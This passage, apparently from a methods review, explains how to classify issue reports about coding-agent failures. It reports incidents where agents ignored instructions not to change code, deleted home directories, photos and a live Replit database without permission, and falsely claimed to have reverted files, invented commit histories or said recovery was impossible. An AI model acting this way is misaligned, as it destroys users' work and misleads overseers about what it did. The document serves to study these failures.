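Filtering rules that work for tool defects can exclude behavioural failures. Besides duplicates, Zhang and colleagues removed issues about obsolete versions or abandoned features, test issues that developers had created on purpose, and reports that did not describe a real defect, including those caused by user misuse or wrong configuration. A count of behavioural failures should include an incident in which an agent wiped a database, even if nobody runs that version any more and engineers have no reason to study its faults. Excluding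 reports for "user misuse" is also risky, because someone screening reports might apply the label to a user who gave an agent broad permissions, even though the agent chose what to do with them.

Two authors read the issues independently, and two others helped resolve disagreements. The two readers' agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. This high score means that they applied the rules in much the same way. They could still have agreed on the wrong answer, and the score doesn't cover the 20,624 issues they never read because those issues were open or had no "bug" label.

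Al Hasan and Biswas rejected 242 of the 789 issues that the models had accepted, including feature requests presented as safety concerns. Their test of operational impact suits behavioural failures better, but someone has to decide whether a problem counts as having an impact if the user noticed it in time.

Even a careful reader can confirm a report that turns out to be false. In late March 2026 a user reported that Claude Code was resetting their project every ten minutes and destroying any changes they had not yet committed. The next day Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, repeated the claim as fact and offered advice on how to stay safe. The user later found that the cause was a tool they had built themselves and left running for a test, and updated the issue to say so.

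Anyone who downloaded the issue on its first day would have had a detailed, alarming and false report. Researchers should therefore retrieve every confirmed issue again shortly before publishing, and read the edits and new comments. This won't catch every mistake, since many users never find the real cause or never correct their reports.

### Secrets and names

Copying thousands of issues into a dataset creates new risks, even though the issues are already public. Users often paste in logs, which may contain passwords, email addresses or file paths that include the user's real name. Reports of credential leakage are especially likely to contain credentials. In one issue collected by Al Hasan and Biswas, the agent had copied secrets from a settings file into a command. A user who pasted that command into a report as evidence would have published the secrets. If the user later removed them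 from the issue, any copy a researcher had already made would still contain them.

The safest time to remove secrets is during the download, before any person or model reads the text. A script can search for strings that look like keys and replace each with a note of its type, such as "database password", to help readers judge how serious the leak was. Researchers should never test whether a key works, since that would mean logging in to someone else's account. If a key is still visible in the public issue, they can warn the user privately.

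Usernames are harder to remove because researchers need them to spot two reports from the same person. They can replace each name with a code and store the list matching names to codes separately. They can also avoid sending the text to another company by screening it on their own computers with an open-weight model, such as one of the three that Al Hasan and Biswas used.

Publishing the data involves a harder compromise between protecting users and letting others check the work. Both teams have put their data online. Releasing only issue numbers and labels would protect users who later delete what they wrote, but then nobody could check how the researchers had classified a deleted issue. Quoting a report without its number offers little protection, because anyone can search for the sentence and find the user who wrote it.

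## Sorting reports into categories

After confirming which reports describe real failures, researchers sort those reports into categories to count how many involved, for example, a deletion or a false claim of success. They write the definitions and rules in a codebook, which should help different readers give the same report the same label. A report can get very different labels under Al Hasan and Biswas's codebook than under Zhang and colleagues' codebook.

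### Building a codebook

Sorting usually starts with open coding, in which a reader goes through a sample of reports without a fixed list of categories and gives each report a short description, or code, such as "agent started the same server five times" or "agent used up all the memory". The reader then merges related codes into categories. Al Hasan and Biswas, for example, merged infinite loops and memory leaks into a category called Resource Exhaustion.

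The first author began with failure modes described in research papers, then open-coded 118 GitHub issues, noting what the user wanted, what the agent did, the consequences, the severity and the likely contributing factors. Starting from papers provided established names for some failures, but it also introduced categories that rarely occur in practice. Copyright violation appears in 10 of the 185 papers but only one of the 547 reports. At least three categories, including errors in translating code between programming languages, contain no reports. None of the papers covered destructive operations, which 134 reports describe.

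Two more annotators then learned the scheme by working through 100 issues together. They labelled sets of 30 and 39 issues on their own, and the team compared their labels with the first author's. The two annotators and the first author then labelled the remaining issues independently. When two of them disagreed, the third led a meeting where they reviewed the definitions and discussed the issue until everyone agreed.

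Meetings where labellers settle their disagreements produce a single set of labels, but they can hide how unclear a definition was. Researchers should therefore keep the labels from before each meeting. If the labellers had to discuss half of the possible fabrications, readers should trust the final count of fabrications less.

The annotators also added codes for new kinds of failure while labelling, and the team finished merging codes only after the labelling was done. This is normal in open coding, but it means the agreement test applies to an earlier version of the codebook. And if a new category appears at the 400th report, someone has to check the first 399 for it.

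Zhang and colleagues used a similar method called open card sorting. Three authors took 200 issues from each of the three products they studied and worked out the categories together, stopping when no new major ones appeared. They chose the sample size using a standard formula for estimating the share of a category that makes up about 20% of the issues. A sample of that size can miss rare categories. Misuse of administrator privileges, for example, caused only 8 of their 3,864 bugs, and a sample of 600 would have roughly a 30% chance of containing none of them. They handled missed categories by adding new ones later when an issue did not fit.

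In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of 705 issues about open-source language models, two annotators separately coded the same random fifth of the issues before grouping their codes together. They then tried the categories on further issues until nothing new came up. Coding separately takes longer than sorting as a group, but it shows where two people naturally divide the reports differently, which a group discussion can hide.

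### Two schemes

Al Hasan and Biswas's final scheme has 33 risk types in seven groups, which they call dimensions. For instance, System Safety includes deletions and runaway use of computing resources, and Behavioral Alignment includes violations of instructions. A report gets every label that fits. Their published counts for each type add up to at least 993 labels on 547 reports, or about 1.8 per report.

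Zhang and colleagues instead classify each bug separately by its type, its cause, what the user saw and which part of the product it affected. Their counts for type and for cause each add up to 3,864, so every bug has exactly one type and one cause. Functional bugs are the largest type, at 67.0%. The largest causes are errors in connecting to other services, at 21.4%, and configuration and setup, at 15.9%. A category called "AI Logic & Behavior" accounts for 10.0%, or 385 bugs.

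Those 385 are an imprecise count of behavioural failures because they include 80 cases in which the product misidentified a model or what the user's subscription allowed, and many of these are probably tool defects. Some behavioural failures may also be filed under other categories. For example, if the agent deleted something without permission, the report could be classed as a security bug by type, and a labeller might put its cause under permissions instead of AI behaviour.

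One category is similar enough in both schemes to compare. Zhang and colleagues attribute 145 bugs, or 3.8%, to the model's failure to follow explicit instructions. Al Hasan and Biswas classify 221 reports, or 40.4%, as Constraint & Instruction Violation. Neither percentage measures how often agents disobey their users. Most of the tenfold difference is probably because only Al Hasan and Biswas had removed tool defects.

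Using separate questions keeps what happened apart from why it happened. Al Hasan and Biswas also do this, recording contributing factors separately from risk types. Allowing only one cause per report means that when a report describes two different failures, one goes unrecorded.

### Coding one report

Claude Code issue 8549, filed on 30 September 2025, shows how the labels work. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live service hosted by Cloudflare without modifying any existing code. The table applies seven of the risk types to this report.

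| Risk type | What the report describes | Does the label apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint & Instruction Violation | The agent edited a configuration file despite the ban on changing existing code | Yes |
| Deception | The agent said it had reverted the file when it had not | Yes |
| Fabrication | The agent said that a comparison with the earlier version showed no changes | Probably not |
| False Assurance | The agent called the work "completed" and uploaded it before the user had checked it | Arguable |
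| API Misuse | The agent added a software library that did not work on Cloudflare's servers | Arguable |
| Authorization Bypass | The agent ignored a written instruction but did not get around a technical barrier | Probably not |
| Destructive Operations | The user mentions downtime and lost hours but no permanently lost data | No |

The first two labels are straightforward, and Al Hasan and Biswas use this issue as their example of both.

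According to the user, the agent stated that "git diff", a command that lists the changes in a project, showed no changes when there were some. Fabrication applies if the agent printed a made-up copy of the command's output, because that is forged evidence. If it only wrote this in a sentence, it made another false claim, which falls under Deception. The word "stated" suggests that it only wrote a sentence, but confirming this would require the session transcript.

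False Assurance requires a flawed or unverified solution and a "highly authoritative tone" that discourages the user from checking. This solution meets the first condition, but the single word "completed" is weak evidence of the second. Careful labellers might disagree about whether it qualifies, so the codebook needs a rule for how confident the agent must sound.

The software library crash is hard to classify as API Misuse, because that definition covers functions used with the wrong types of data, arguments in the wrong order or faulty logic, whereas this library could not run in that environment at all. Al Hasan and Biswas cite the crash under a contributing factor, Tool & API Misconfiguration, which fits better. Without a separate field for contributing factors, a labeller would have to broaden a risk type to include the crash or leave it out.

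The paper defines Authorization Bypass as getting around access controls, lists of forbidden actions or permission boundaries. A sentence in a prompt is none of these. But elsewhere the paper says the category also includes commands executed "without user verification", and the user in issue 8549 uses the same words to complain that the agent uploaded its code. A labeller who relied on the looser description could apply the label to this issue. This is a good reason to keep one authoritative definition of each category, with any exceptions next to it.

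Under Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the issue would probably be a functional bug caused by a failure to follow instructions. Their list of symptoms has separate entries for unauthorised modifications and for cases in which the system falsely says it carried out an action. A labeller who could choose only one would have to leave out either the forbidden edit or the false claim about reverting it. Allowing several labels is therefore better for counting behavioural failures, although it makes the totals harder to read.

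### Deception, fabrication and false assurance

Agents' false claims about work done are a good test of a codebook because the categories are so similar. Al Hasan and Biswas divide them into Deception (86 reports), Fabrication (53) and False Assurance (50). Suppose an agent has not run a project's tests. If it writes "I ran the tests and they pass", the report belongs under Deception, because the agent claims an action it did not take. If it also prints a convincing log of the test run that never happened, the report belongs under Fabrication. If it says nothing about tests but declares the code ready for production, the report belongs under False Assurance, because the claim is about the quality of the work.

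In the study's example of false assurance, an agent presented code as ready for production although it had 16 serious flaws that could let an attacker insert commands into database queries. The agent may have done everything it said it did but been wrong about the result. Some of the 50 cases of false assurance would therefore not count as false reports under the narrower definition, which covers only untrue claims that an action happened or succeeded.

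Claude Code issue 7268 is the study's example of fabrication. A user told the agent to keep the existing design of a program's data-collection code. The agent rewrote it anyway, and the new code crashed. The agent then explained the crash by inventing a commit history, the record of who changed the code and when. The user put "Deception/Coverups" in the issue's title, but the issue counts as fabrication under the codebook because the agent made up a record that looked like evidence.

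The definition's wording, forging evidence "to simulate task completion", does not quite fit issue 7268, where the agent used the false history to shift the blame for a crash. A better definition would cover any invented record that the agent presents as real, whatever the record seems to support, including made-up test logs, commit histories and command output.

The relationship between the first two categories is also unclear. Al Hasan and Biswas say that the categories are mutually exclusive, but they also say that deception requires an unsupported claim and that fabrication requires forged evidence as well. A report of an agent that claims success and backs the claim with a fake log therefore meets both definitions. A labeller could give it both labels or only the more specific one, and one sentence in the codebook would settle which. The 86 deceptions and 53 fabrications would come from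 86 reports if labellers always gave both labels in such cases, and from 139 if they always gave one.

All three labels describe what an agent wrote, not what it intended, and a user's report can't support much more than that. The user sees the same false claim that a file was reverted whether the agent never tried, tried and misread an error message, or received a false success message from a faulty harness.

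An apparent confession is also poor evidence of a motive. In issue 7268 the agent later wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." It wrote this in a conversation with an angry user, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true. The sentence does support the label, since the agent is admitting that its earlier account was wrong.

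Zhang and colleagues divide false reports differently. They classify 45 bugs in which the system reported an action it had not carried out as problems with the model's output. They classify another 151, in which status messages did not match what had happened, as usability problems. The second group may include messages from the harness, such as a progress bar that shows success after a failed installation. Anyone counting agents' false reports would have to reread all 196 to find out whether the model or the harness had produced each message.

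### Counting overlapping labels

In the study by Al Hasan and Biswas, the three most common labels are Constraint & Instruction Violation (40.4% of reports), Destructive Operations (24.5%), and Authorization Bypass (18.3%). A report can have more than one label, so adding these percentages would overstate the share of reports with at least one of the three. For example, if an agent deletes a folder after the user has told it to leave the folder alone, the report gets two labels, and the total of 83.2% counts it twice.

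The correct total for three labels A, B and C is

A + B + C − (A and B) − (A and C) − (B and C) + (A and B and C),

where "A and B" means the number of reports with both labels. The last term is there because a report with all three labels is added three times and then subtracted three times, and so would otherwise vanish.

The paper says that the three labels account for the majority of failures. This is likely to be true, but the published percentages don't prove it, because they don't show how many reports have more than one of these labels. The labels cover 221, 134 and 100 reports. Together they cover 455 reports (83.2%) if no report has more than one of them, but only 221 (40.4%) if every report with the second or third label also has the first. Readers would need the labels on each report to check the claim.

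The same problem affects the total for false reports. Al Hasan and Biswas add the 86, 53 and 50 reports and describe the result as 189 incidents, which is right only if no report has more than one of the labels. The number of reports could be from 86 to 189, or 16% to 35% of the whole set. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues can add 21.4% and 15.9% to say that 37.3% of their bugs came from integration or configuration errors, because each bug has only one cause.

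Overlapping labels can also distort trends. Al Hasan and Biswas report that monthly volume roughly doubled between June and July 2025, from 47 to 100, but these are counts of labels rather than reports. Twice as many people may have filed reports in July. Some of the increase could instead come from longer reports that each described more failures, which might happen if users began asking their agents to write them. A chart of reports per month would help distinguish between the two explanations.

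Finally, a study can give different totals for the same term. The table of risk types lists 53 reports with fabrication, but the paper also says that agents resorted to fabrication 60 times during bug fixing alone. The second figure comes from a comparison of what users wanted with what agents did, which the team recorded separately from the risk types. The two fields evidently used different rules or counted different things, so anyone quoting a number for fabrication needs to say which field it came from.

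### Measuring agreement

A codebook is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. The simplest measure of this is the share of reports on which two labellers agree, but that can look impressive when a category is rare. Suppose two people decide whether each of 100 reports describes fabrication, with these invented results:

| | Second labeller: yes | Second labeller: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
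| First labeller: yes | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| First labeller: no | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The labellers agreed on 92 of the 100 reports (8 "yes" and 84 "no"), so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.92. But most of this agreement comes from reports that obviously have nothing to do with fabrication. The labellers agreed on only 8 of the 16 reports that at least one of them marked "yes".

Calculating Cohen's kappa starts with the agreement expected by chance. Each labeller said yes to 12% of the reports. If both had handed out their answers at random in those proportions, they would both have said yes to 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4% and both said no to 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4%. The expected agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.789. Kappa is

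κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.92 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.62.

The labellers achieved 62% of the possible improvement over chance agreement, which researchers usually consider decent but not excellent. This figure describes their consistency more fairly than "92% agreement" does.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two people labelled the kinds of information in 500 issues. For the label "summary", they agreed on 96.6% of the issues, but kappa was close to zero. Almost every issue contains a summary, so both people said yes nearly every time. If each had said yes to 98% of the issues at random, they would still have agreed on about 96%. The near-zero kappa here means that too few issues lacked a summary to test whether the labellers could recognise those issues. The study sensibly reports both measures, and its median kappa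 across all the labels was 0.57.

The scores of 0.93 and 1.00 that Al Hasan and Biswas report look very high next to that figure. But they come from only 30 and 39 issues. The score of 1.00 means that the labels matched perfectly, but by the rule of three, no disagreements in a random sample of 39 is still consistent with disagreement on up to about 8% of issues, or about 40 of the 547 reports.

The test is weaker still for individual categories. If the 69 issues resembled the full set, they contained about seven cases of fabrication and one or two of False Refusal, in which an agent treats a legitimate request as forbidden. They may well have contained no case of Resource Overprovisioning, the label for the $2,400 Azure bill, since only two reports in the full set have it. A single kappa for the whole scheme can be high because people agree on the common, easy labels, even if they disagree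 on a rare one with a vague definition.

The annotators had also just learned the scheme on 100 issues, and the score measured how well they matched the scheme's designer. High agreement therefore shows that the training worked, but not that someone with only the written codebook would choose the same labels, which another research team would need to repeat the study. A better test would be to give the codebook and a few hundred reports to people outside the team, then publish a separate kappa for each category along with the number of reports that received it. The team could also have calculated kappa from the independent labels on the rest of the dataset, before the meetings to settle disagreements.

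The kappa of 0.82 reported by Zhang and colleagues measures how well two readers agreed on which issues to keep, so it is not evidence that they would have agreed on whether configuration or AI behaviour caused a bug.

### Language models as labellers

Because there are so many reports, researchers increasingly use language models to label them. The results depend heavily on the wording of the categories. In *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results*, Asad, Yasir and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, three sets of instructions for deciding which of 5,591 hand-labelled reports described bugs.

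When the model sorted reports using a short list of categories such as bug, feature, documentation and question, it found 98% of the real bugs, but only 61% of the reports it labelled as bugs were real bugs. For example, human labellers had classified a report about a misspelling of "Transaction" in a project's code as refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does. The model's list had no refactoring category, and it labelled the report a bug.

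Asad and colleagues then gave the model the 13 definitions that Herzig and colleagues had written for human readers in 2013. Precision rose to 91%, but recall fell to 65%. Finally, they shortened some definitions and clarified others, for example by explaining that repairing a broken test counts as fixing a bug. This version reached 83% precision and 88% recall, and 96% and 93% on 382 newly labelled reports from other collections. The model stayed the same, so the whole difference came from the codebook. Classifying each report cost about $0.0003.

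Deciding whether something is a bug is easier than telling deception from fabrication. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) tested a task closer to separating behavioural failures from other problems. Six models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified 428 issues from JavaScript projects as a bug in the project itself, a bug caused by something outside it, or not a bug. The best combination of model and prompt was right 81.5% of the time.

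Gupta and colleagues also read the models' explanations and found that those for wrong answers often mishandled contradictory evidence or started from a conclusion and then justified it. Splitting the task into two steps, first whether there was a bug and then where it came from, raised the best accuracy to 82.7%, which is about five more issues classified correctly. The first step was harder, with a best accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 90.7% for the second. A similar weakness would be a serious problem for coding-agent reports, where researchers must first decide whether the agent did something wrong or the user is describing a tool defect. Newer models would probably do better, but that would need testing on this kind of report.

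Other evidence suggests that models do best when a short text contains all the information a task requires. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) compared GPT-5.1 with people on 200 code-review comments and found kappas of 0.86 to 1.00 for the comments' nature, type and civility. A reader can usually judge whether a comment is polite from the comment alone. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024) tested six models on ten labelling tasks. According to the summary in *From Brittle to Robust* (2026), the models reached moderate to substantial agreement with people on six tasks and did much worse on those that required more context, such as judging warnings from code-checking software.

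The 2024 study also proposed a low-effort way to spot unsuitable tasks by having several models label the same items and checking whether they agree. Low agreement is a useful warning, but high agreement is less reassuring because the models could all misread the codebook in the same way. Agreement is also difficult to summarise when there are many possible labels. *LabelMate* (2026) calculated one kappa for each pair of models over 13,210 reports and 275 labels, which makes more than 3.6 million yes-or-no decisions. Nearly all of these must be "no", and a few common labels can dominate the score.

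The strongest argument for keeping people involved is that models tend to use the categories they are given. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* labelled its issues by hand partly because its annotators expected a model to push unfamiliar problems into generic categories. This tendency matters most while researchers are still building the codebook, because an odd report may be the first example of a new category. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) argues more generally that people need to validate a model's labels for each new concept, even if the model has done well on other tasks.

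Small error rates can greatly distort the count for a rare category. Suppose 53 of 547 reports actually involve fabrication, and a model finds 90% of them but also wrongly applies the label to 5% of the others. It would label about 48 reports correctly and about 25 wrongly, for a total of 73. That overstates the number of fabrication reports by more than a third, even though the model classified almost 95% of all reports correctly.

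Researchers can correct such a total if they know the model's error rates. They first subtract the number of false labels they would expect if no report involved fabrication, which is 5% of 547, or about 27. They then divide the remaining 46 by 0.85 (90% minus 5%) and get about 54, close to the true number. To estimate the two rates, they have to hand-label a random sample of the same kind of reports, including some that the model labelled as not fabrication. The sample must contain a reasonable number of real fabrications, or the corrected count will be as uncertain as the original.

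## Destructive deletion

Destructive deletion is the unauthorised removal or overwriting of data, code or system files. Users notice it more readily than most failures because something they had is gone. It is harder to label than it sounds, because coding agents routinely delete things as part of their work, and most of those deletions are what the developer wanted.

Al Hasan and Biswas define their Destructive Operations label more narrowly, limiting it to irreversible commands that permanently delete something without authorisation. Some well-known cases don't clearly meet that definition.

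### Deciding what counts

Overwriting should count as deletion when it destroys content the user wanted to keep. If an agent fills a working file with placeholders, the file remains, but the owner loses as much as if the agent had deleted it. Al Hasan and Biswas have a separate label, Data Corruption, for damage that leaves the underlying files in place, and a labeller could reasonably choose it here. A codebook could settle this by labelling replaced content as deletion and content that is still there but garbled as corruption.

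Line counts can't replace this judgement. Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code, counts a changed line as one deletion and one addition, so ordinary editing constantly adds to the deletion count. spikelab, in *claude code ate my repo*, describes discovering that Git had stopped tracking 876 files containing 181,122 lines. The files were still on the disk and the project's history was intact, so the user had a scare and lost some time, but lost no work. Git's statistics would probably show an enormous deletion, although nothing had been deleted.

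Permanent loss is a poor test for the deletion label because recovery often depends on luck. Docker, a software company that sells sandboxes for agents, describes a case involving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent. Nick Davidov, an investor, asked it to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos, using terminal commands that bypassed the Trash. Davidov recovered them because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. The agent would have deleted the folder whether or not that copy existed. Labellers should therefore label the deletion itself and record recovery in a separate field. That field should allow "unknown", since many users file a report before they have finished looking for a backup.

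In the Davidov case, the user also requested a deletion, but the agent made it too broad. In other cases the user never asked for any deletion. According to *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, Gemini CLI deleted a folder called "Claude-code-experiments" without permission. The user suspected hostility towards a competitor and asked Gemini whether it "hates Claude". A labeller can record the unrequested deletion and ignore the suspected motive, since the only evidence of hostility is the folder's name and a later conversation.

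It helps to label two kinds of unauthorised deletion separately because they go wrong at different points. Either the agent was right to delete something but deleted the wrong thing, or it should not have deleted anything. A proposed deletion that never happened is a near miss and belongs in neither group. In Claude Code issue 9551, for example, an agent relied on an out-of-date notes file and proposed deleting working login code to rebuild it.

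An agent can delete files by running a command directly or by writing a script and running it. Both count as deletions by the agent, because it chose the script's contents. The codebook should still record which method the agent used, because a permission prompt for a script may show only the script's name and not the deletions inside it. If the user wrote the script and told the agent to run it, a hidden fault in the script counts as the user's error.

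### How often users report it

Al Hasan and Biswas applied the Destructive Operations label, which describes what the agent did, to 134 of their 547 confirmed reports (24.5%). They recorded data loss, a consequence for the user, in 170 reports (31.1%). Their definition of data loss also includes corrupted files and damage to a repository's state, so an agent can cause it without running a destructive command.

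At least 36 reports must therefore involve data loss but lack the Destructive Operations label. The ten reports of Data Corruption can account for at most ten of these. The number would be higher than 36 if some of the 134 deletions caused no recorded loss, perhaps because the user restored the files. The published totals don't show how many reports are in both groups.

Some of the recorded consequences may not have happened. Al Hasan and Biswas use issue 9551, the near miss with the login code, to illustrate lost functionality, although the agent wrote that it "would have broken" the system. If the annotators treated data loss the same way, the 170 include some losses that users prevented.

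The study links 77 destructive operations to bug fixing and 65 to setup or configuration. The total of 142 exceeds the 134 reports with the label, so some reports apparently count under both tasks. If each report counts at most once per task, the two tasks together cover between 77 and 134 of the reports, or 57% to 100%. A separate field for the agent's actual behaviour gives 47 cases of "Destructive Deletion" during setup and configuration instead of 65.

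Deletion is probably over-represented among the confirmed reports. As Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge, issue trackers favour failures that are severe and easy to see, and a missing folder is easier to see than a false claim about a test.

### Deleting the home directory

On macOS and Linux, a program called the shell runs the commands that a user or agent types. Before running a command, the shell replaces the character `~` with the path to the user's home directory, which holds documents, settings and often saved passwords. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation.

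Claude Code issue 12637, from 28 November 2025, shows how those two facts can combine. In Docker's account, the failure happened in these steps:

1. The agent mistakenly created a folder whose name was literally `~`. This can happen when a path that starts with `~` reaches a program that doesn't make the shell's substitution.
2. The agent later tried to clean up the stray folder.
3. It ran `rm -rf ~` without putting quotation marks around the name.
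4. The shell replaced `~` with the location of the user's real home directory.
5. The `rm` program received that location and deleted what it found there.

Writing `rm -rf "~"` would have removed only the stray folder. The agent had a sensible aim and got the quoting wrong, so this is a deletion with the wrong target.

Docker's account gives the mechanism but not the user's request, the log or any reply from Anthropic. It also places the issue "two weeks" after another one filed on 21 October, but the gap was more than five weeks. The mechanism is still technically sound, but the error is a reason to check the original issue before coding any of the details.

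In a more famous case in December, a Reddit user, u/LovesWorkin, asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository and lost most of the files on a Mac. Willison (2025) quotes the diagnosis Claude gave after reading the user's log, which contained the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The last item is the home directory. Claude added that the agent had included it "accidentally", but that is Claude's interpretation of the log.

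Docker offers several guesses about why the agent added `~/`, such as a pattern copied from its training data, but says that nobody knows. This repository may also have contained a stray folder named `~`. If so, the agent was listing four folders it had seen, and the cause was the same as in issue 12637. A listing of the repository from before the deletion would show whether the folder existed. Docker also prints a version of the user's prompt that asks for the removal of test files, patches and plans. This looks like a reconstruction made to fit the command, and a labeller who took it for the real prompt would think the user had requested three of the four deletions.

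The same thing has happened in another product. *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, a first-person report on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that ran `rm -rf ~ && ls -la` while helping with a web demo. macOS's built-in protections blocked some of the deletions, but the user still lost personal files. The second half of the command lists the contents of the current folder, so the command may well have been meant to delete something inside the project and then check the result, but the user's report isn't enough to confirm this.

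In issue 10077, the October report that Docker mentions, Mike Wolak described a deletion that began at the root of the file system, the folder that contains all the others. The log had thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as /bin and /etc. These are good evidence that the command reached far beyond the project, because work confined to the project would not normally involve those folders. They do not show why the agent targeted the root. Wolak had not switched off permission prompts, and Docker blames Claude Code for failing to detect the danger before the user approved the command.

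Anthropic's visible response to Wolak was to add the labels "bug" and "area:security". That may mean little, since by March 2026 a Claude model was labelling new issues automatically. A clearer response is that Claude Code now asks before removing the root or home directory, even in the mode that skips all other permission prompts. Anthropic describes this as a "circuit breaker against model error", though users of that mode can turn the prompt off. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic also added a setting that stops Claude Code's three file-editing tools from writing outside the folders the user has opened. The setting does not cover shell commands, so it would not have stopped any of these deletions.

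A check for dangerous commands works best when the dangerous path is visible in the command, but scripts often store the path in a variable, a named value that can change before the deletion runs. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", which usually means that two parts of a program used the same name for different things. A labeller would need the script to verify this, because the command that started it might look harmless.

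### Following links out of a folder

In September 2026 a developer on Windows asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of a project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the copy in place, so it wrote a new one that would first delete the old copy. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) is the fullest account.

The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. A safe clean-up script checks for junctions and removes only the links. According to the developer's analysis, this script entered each junction like a normal folder and deleted the files in the folder it led to, which belonged to the live project.

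The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 were in the old copy, and the developer concluded that the other 48,218 were live files. The run took 103 seconds, too fast for anyone to realistically step in. Afterwards, the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something.

The number of live files deleted comes from subtracting the copy's 7,332 files from the 55,550 deletions in the log. This is a reasonable inference, because the log could show more deletions than the copy had files only if the script deleted files elsewhere or logged some files more than once. A list of the deleted paths would show which happened. Antipov says nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

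Press coverage doesn't provide that confirmation. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relied on a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted, and SC Media UK relied on TechRadar. SC Media UK adds that the project analysed historical stock-options data and that the agent had completed most of its other tasks successfully. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* agrees with Antipov that the agent wrote the faulty script, so the deletion counts as the agent's.

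The deletion also reached the folder where Git stores the project's history, which developers normally use to undo mistakes. This developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. Antipov includes no response from Anthropic, but notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, a Microsoft feature for running Linux inside Windows.

This probably wasn't the first such case. yurukusa's *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters* lists issue 36339, in which a deletion followed junctions into the folder that holds every user's files on a Windows machine. It also lists issue 49129, from April 2026, which involved no links. Claude moved about 1,500 files into a subfolder and then deleted the parent folder. Each step could look reasonable alone, and the files were lost only because of the order. The page promotes protection against such accidents, so researchers should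 use it to find the original issues and then code those.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't even show what the delete command targeted. When Saw_Moe lost a folder of source code in Google's Antigravity, the agent explained that it had been trying to delete a smaller folder called "[id]" that was causing a conflict. It said that a Windows delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes and "went rogue". But the agent quoted the command without the path it was given, so its explanation can't establish whether it named the wrong folder or the command misread the right one.

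### Losing code during a long repair

Claude Code issue 6787 describes an eight-hour session in which an agent, without running any single disastrous command, deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work. The system failed completely, and the user said that 23 days of development were "compromised".

Damage like this can build up through ordinary edits. The agent fixes one fault and breaks something else, then keeps rewriting from the broken version instead of returning to the last one that worked. Al Hasan and Biswas blame the agent's inability to backtrack. That explanation fits the outcome, but a summary written after eight hours can't show what happened at each step, and the agent may have deleted most of the code in one bad rewrite near the end.

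The two line counts probably came from Git because they are so precise, though the quoted passage doesn't include their source. The user judged that the old code was "functional" and the new code was not. That judgement is believable, since the user had to run both, but it is less certain than the line counts.

If the counts came from Git, the loss may not have been permanent. Git counts deleted lines by comparing the current files with an earlier saved version, so the 3,421 lines must still have existed in that version when someone made the count. Yet Al Hasan and Biswas use this issue as their main example of a permanent deletion and as an example of irreversible harm at the top of their severity scale. They also describe the 23 days of work as destroyed, which is stronger than the user's word. The paper mentions no reply from Anthropic. A cautious labeller would record that the agent overwrote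 working code without being asked, and that it is unknown whether the code was recovered.

### The Replit database

The best-known deletion by a coding agent happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service for building and running software online. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database.

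Lemkin posted screenshots of the conversation that followed, in which the agent admitted deleting the data without permission and said it had "panicked" after its database queries returned no results. They are good evidence of what the agent wrote but, as with other agents' confessions, weak evidence of why it acted. The empty results are the more useful part of the explanation because a query log could confirm them.

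The deletion itself is better supported than most cases in an issue tracker, because the company confirmed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate the databases used for development from those serving real users. That change limits what an agent can reach when it makes a bad decision, but does not make bad decisions less likely.

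The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, could not recover the data. Lemkin tried one and it worked. A full coding of the incident would therefore include a broken instruction, an unrequested deletion and a false statement about recovery. If the definition of deletion required permanent loss, the deletion label would not apply, even though the agent had wiped a live database and its owner had good reason to think the data was gone.

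## Credential leakage

When an agent leaks a password, key or token, the credential keeps working, so the user may not notice. Leakage is also harder to label than deletion, because a coding agent copies text to many places, and secrets belong in some of them.

Agents come across secrets because developers keep them close to the code. Many projects have a `.env` file, which holds settings such as a database password. Developers normally tell Git to leave it out of the project's history. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists other secrets that an agent can pick up from a developer's machine, including keys for GitHub, cloud services and package registries. Ideally, a laptop would hold only test credentials. But *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (eve.gd, 2026) points out that smaller services may have no test mode and take a lot of time to imitate, so live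 keys can end up in `.env` files too.

### Where a secret can go

The table suggests a coding rule for each place a secret can reach.

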